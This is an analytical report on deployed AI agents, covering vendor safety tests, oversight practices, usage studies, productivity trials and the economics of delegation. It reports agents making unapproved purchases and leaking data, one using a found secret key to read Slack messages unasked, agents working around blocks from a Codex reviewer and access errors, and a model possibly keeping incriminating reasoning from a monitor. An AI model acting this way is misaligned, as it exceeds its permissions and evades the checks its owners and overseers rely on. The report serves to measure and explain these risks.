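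### Tests closer to office work

OpenAI's internal computer-use safety test gives agents tasks in email, messaging, project management and sales programs. These are closer to what customers want than attacks on software, which few will request. The instructions are ambiguous, similar files are easy to confuse and the permissions are complicated, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI counts unintended outcomes such as unapproved purchases, dashboards shared too widely and deleted data.

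The launch figures, 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra, came from OpenAI's simpler research set-up, in which Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 9.5%. The system card gives results for what appears to be the same test in another set-up, with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. This policy sets out when the model should stop and ask for approval.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
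|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the default policy, the reduction from Sol to Astra is about 63%, rather than the 89% that OpenAI quotes to businesses. The 63% reduction is still a good result, and the fairer comparison for someone who already uses Sol with confirmations on.

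Because OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke misbehaviour, the rates should be much lower in ordinary work. To estimate how much lower, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff and had each model produce the next turn in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 cases, about one in 1,600, and by Sol in 73. In one case, Astra was investigating why a service was sending duplicate notifications when it found the service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

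Some of the improvement may not be real, because the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning and Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. The rate for whole jobs could also be higher, since one turn is only part of a job. On the other hand, the simulation didn't include a person who could refuse a request.

### What the safeguards cost

A confirmation policy is an instruction, and the model has to recognise when it applies. That may be why the policy barely changed Astra's results. Astra already avoided most of the obvious mistakes, and it can't ask for approval of a transfer that it doesn't realise is sensitive. The policy also causes delays, because an agent that reaches a purchase at midnight has to wait until its owner wakes up. In Codex, Astra can work on other parts of the job while it waits, and can make reasonable assumptions about minor questions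 if nobody answers. If it asks too often, its owner may start approving requests without reading them.

Restricted permissions don't depend on the model's judgement in the same way. Administrators can limit Astra to approved websites and applications and control its uploads and downloads. An agent without access to the payroll system can't easily leak salaries by mistake or because of a malicious email, but it also can't answer an unexpected question about payroll. Somebody has to decide in advance how much access each job needs, since too little leaves the agent stuck and too much recreates Lemkin's problem.

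When the automated reviewer in Codex blocks a command, it also tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI tested whether its models follow this instruction. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum effort, mostly by trying something similar, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was an access error or a warning in the workplace software, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%, though OpenAI says the stakes were mostly low.

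A reviewer saves people from approving every action themselves, but when it blocks legitimate work, the agent has to find a safer method or give up. A more lenient reviewer would interrupt the agent less often but would also miss more actions it should block.

If all these measures fail, it helps if the action can be undone. An earlier checkpoint let Lemkin recover his data after a day or so of worry. Companies can have agents edit copies, move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, and save emails as drafts. Someone then has to approve the final version, which uses up some of the time saved. Rollback doesn't help once information has leaked. Hugging Face could change its passwords, but anyone who had read its private code would still know what was in it.

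Long-running agents make this harder, because permission for one job doesn't necessarily extend to the next. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without the user saying so. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the oversteps was severe. An owner could start each job in a fresh session with its own permissions, but would lose much of the continuity that makes an always-on agent attractive.

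## How organisations use agents

AI companies can see how their customers use agents, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published large studies of this use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which people now also use for documents, data and email. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors from universities. They compared individual accounts, accounts held through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers didn't read the messages.

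Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The total was over 5 million by early June, and about a fifth of them were knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). But the three groups used it very differently:

| June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
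| ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex in the past four weeks | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of the output tokens from both products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill (saved instructions for a repeated job) that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The second row makes Codex look more widely used in organisations than it is, because a few people use it very heavily. Codex accounted for 88.3% of all output tokens generated for engineers in these organisations, but its share was 26.8% for the average engineer. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

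More than 10% of all Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week, and 28.6% of those at OpenAI ran five or more. These figures are based on each person's busiest moment, so they don't show how many agents people usually run. Two agents counted as simultaneous if they overlapped for over 30 seconds. Codex users also don't always use it as an agent. About 40% of turns (a turn is one request and the work that follows it) involved no outside tool.

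OpenAI is an unusual workplace because its staff can use as much AI as they like, know the models well and share advice about them. In legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output went from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. Johnston and colleagues think OpenAI may show what other workplaces will look like once agents are easy to adopt. That may be true of software companies, but few law firms will have unlimited tokens and direct access to the agent's developers.

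### Asking for a day's work

In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users in the study made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. In May 2026, 25.6% did.

A request for long work doesn't show that the agent finished it, and Johnston and colleagues didn't measure success. If someone types "build me an accounting system", the classifier may estimate that a person would need three weeks, and the request counts the same whether the agent returns a working system or a login page and some empty menus. The researchers found that the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. They think people start with the main job and then refine it, but some later requests could be repairs. Even at OpenAI, agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October.

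The eight-hour figure comes only from individual accounts, a 0.1% sample of those whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, so it doesn't show what organisations delegate. A small model, GPT-5 mini, estimated how long the tasks would take a person. In a test on 1,000 programming-contest problems, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. That is good enough to tell an easy problem from a hard one, but contest problems are short, so the test can't show whether the model can distinguish six hours of office work from ten. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the estimates in a footnote as directional rather than exact.

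People who send more requests are also more likely to send at least one long one. If each of $n$ requests in a month has a chance $q$ of exceeding eight hours, the share of users who cross the line is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ unchanged, users would have to send about 14 times as many requests for the share to rise from 2.1% to 25.6%. Heavier use probably can't explain the whole increase, but it could explain a good part. If people sent three times as many requests, a less than fivefold rise in $q$ would be enough, instead of a twelvefold one. People were evidently trying bigger jobs, though the increase per request may be much smaller than the twelvefold rise in the share.

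### Short leashes in production

Most of the agents that businesses were using by late 2025 worked on their own only for short stretches. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

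Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change the plan. By Anthropic's stricter definition, many of these systems would be workflows rather than agents.

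People do most of the checking of agents' results. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate results, 74% relied on human review and 52% used another model as a judge, often alongside people. Some teams send results to an expert when the judging model has low confidence and check a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own. In insurance, a team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is delayed or the company loses money.

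Teams also limit the damage an agent can do. One agent that investigates software failures can read the live system but not change it, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to do. About half of the systems served the company's own employees, who can spot errors before a customer does.

The survey by Pan and colleagues is useful evidence about agents that companies kept, but not about how often agent projects succeed. They recruited participants through their own networks and events linked to Berkeley, and their main analysis leaves out projects that never reached a pilot. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when the leading models included Claude Opus 4.1, so a survey today would probably find longer agent runs.

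### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of behaviour instead of asking people. It covers Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and 998,481 individual tool calls by customers' own agents. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

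People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each command, while an experienced user may let the agent run and stop it on noticing that it is editing the wrong file.

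Anthropic interprets this as people changing how they supervise rather than losing interest in supervising, which seems right for many of them. The figures may also reflect who stays, because people who found they couldn't trust the agent presumably gave up long before session 750. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way, whereas someone who lets an agent draft contracts would have to read them all.

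On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). People most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32% of interruptions). An agent that asked for missing information at the start would save time.

Among customers' own agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and tended to overcount human involvement, so the 73% is an upper limit. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, some of which may have been simulations. A person was involved in 67% of calls for the most complex goals, compared with 87% for the simplest.

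Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because METR's time horizons were far longer than the turns Anthropic observed. The comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs. A company may also have good reason to limit an agent's autonomy if the agent succeeds only half the time.

More recent surveys find agents spreading, mostly in large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. "Scaling" could mean anything from use in one department to use across the whole company, and McKinsey sells advice on the subject.

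Companies may also be getting more cautious about removing people from the process. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% either let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. These figures combine companies that already do this with those that only plan to, so plans may have changed more than practice. A 19-point fall in a month could also reflect a different mix of respondents. However, news of the break-in at Hugging Face came out in July and probably changed some people's minds.

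Evidence that companies are cutting back is mostly anecdotal. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that Adobe, Salesforce, Kyndryl and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan learned to make fewer, more targeted deployments. Fortune looked for companies that used agents extensively, and four companies selected this way can't show how common cutting back is.

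### METR's developer trials

Usage figures don't show whether agents save time. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

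The slowdown measured with coding tools from February to June 2025 is now mainly of historical interest, although people still cite it as evidence against coding agents. Those tools predate most of the agents in use today. The gap between developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured speed is still relevant, because many companies judge their agents by asking staff whether they help.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect.

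The second trial was harder to interpret because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from a trial, the trial will show no saving.

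Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Some developers completed fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them.

Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up is probably larger than they measured, but call their data very weak evidence of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that recent models "cause material acceleration", which the confidence intervals alone don't establish. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect. The most likely reading is that AI had started to save these developers time by late 2025. METR's newer pilot gives everyone the same task, which avoids the problem of withheld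 tasks.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, although a plain one would have done. METR's staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

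METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so the 80% is closer to an informed judgement than a measurement.

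### More code, but not much more finished software

The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records of programming, project tracking and meetings from 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares changes at firms that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or never. The comparison works if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths, which is plausible because legal and security approval takes longer at some firms than at others.

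After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly, and the increase could have been due to chance. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the pieces of work had got bigger.

Much of the extra code was held up in review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Agents let engineers produce more changes, but colleagues still have to read them and have no more time to do so than before.

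The study also found no measurable change in the firms' overall employment. It can't show the effects of agents released since March 2026, and firms may learn to review faster. Its results are averages across everyone at a firm, including engineers who never used the agent. But it measures finished work and doesn't depend on opinions of the tools, so it deserves more weight than token counts or surveys.

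### When delegation pays

Checking costs money whether or not the agent succeeds. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours at an hourly cost of $w$. An agent attempts it for a price $a$ and succeeds with probability $p$. A person reviews the result in $c$ hours and catches a share $d$ of failures, which they redo from the beginning. Each failure they miss costs $L$. The average cost of delegating is then

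$$a + wc + (1-p)\left[\,d\,wT + (1-d)\,L\,\right],$$

and delegating pays if this is less than $wT$, the cost of doing the task by hand.

A three-hour programming task costs $300 if a developer does it at $100 an hour, midway between the two rates METR paid its developers. In this example, an agent costs $25, about what GPT-5.5 cost per task on OSWorld 2.0, and succeeds 46% of the time, the rate OpenAI reported for its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. The other inputs are assumptions: half an hour of review that catches 90% of failures, and a cost of $1,000 for each failure it misses.

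| | Agent | Review | Redoing failures | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $25 | $50 | $146 | $54 | $275 |
| Free agent | $0 | $50 | $146 | $54 | $250 |
| Review takes an hour | $25 | $100 | $146 | $54 | $325 |
| Review catches only 70% | $25 | $50 | $113 | $162 | $350 |
| Agent succeeds 80% of the time | $25 | $50 | $54 | $20 | $149 |
| 80% success, missed error costs $10,000 | $25 | $50 | $54 | $200 | $329 |

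In the starting case, delegating saves only $25. It loses money if the review is slower or less careful, but at an 80% success rate it costs half as much as having the person do the work. To save money, delegation needs a success rate of at least 39% if a missed error costs $1,000, and at least 82% if it costs $10,000.

The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed said model costs were negligible compared with expert labour. That is nearly true of a $25 agent, but Claude Opus 4.8 costs $72 on the same benchmark, and at that price the starting case would cost $322 and lose money. Total spending can also grow quickly, as Emberson found for OpenAI's researchers in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

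Running more agents at once doesn't reduce the time a person has to spend on each task. In the starting case, a delegated task takes a person almost two hours on average, half an hour to review it and about an hour and a half to redo the failures. One person could therefore complete about four tasks in an eight-hour day, compared with 2.7 by hand, whether they ran three agents or thirty. With an 80% success rate, they could complete nearly eight.

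The example leaves out that a failed attempt may contain useful work and that the person may make mistakes too, both of which favour the agent. If someone working alone made the $10,000 mistake 5% of the time and nobody checked their work, doing the task by hand would cost $800 on average. Delegating it to the agent with 80% success would cost $419, including the cost of mistakes people make when they redo its failures. A company needs to know its own error rate to make this comparison, but only 39% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey had been compared with existing software or with people doing the work.
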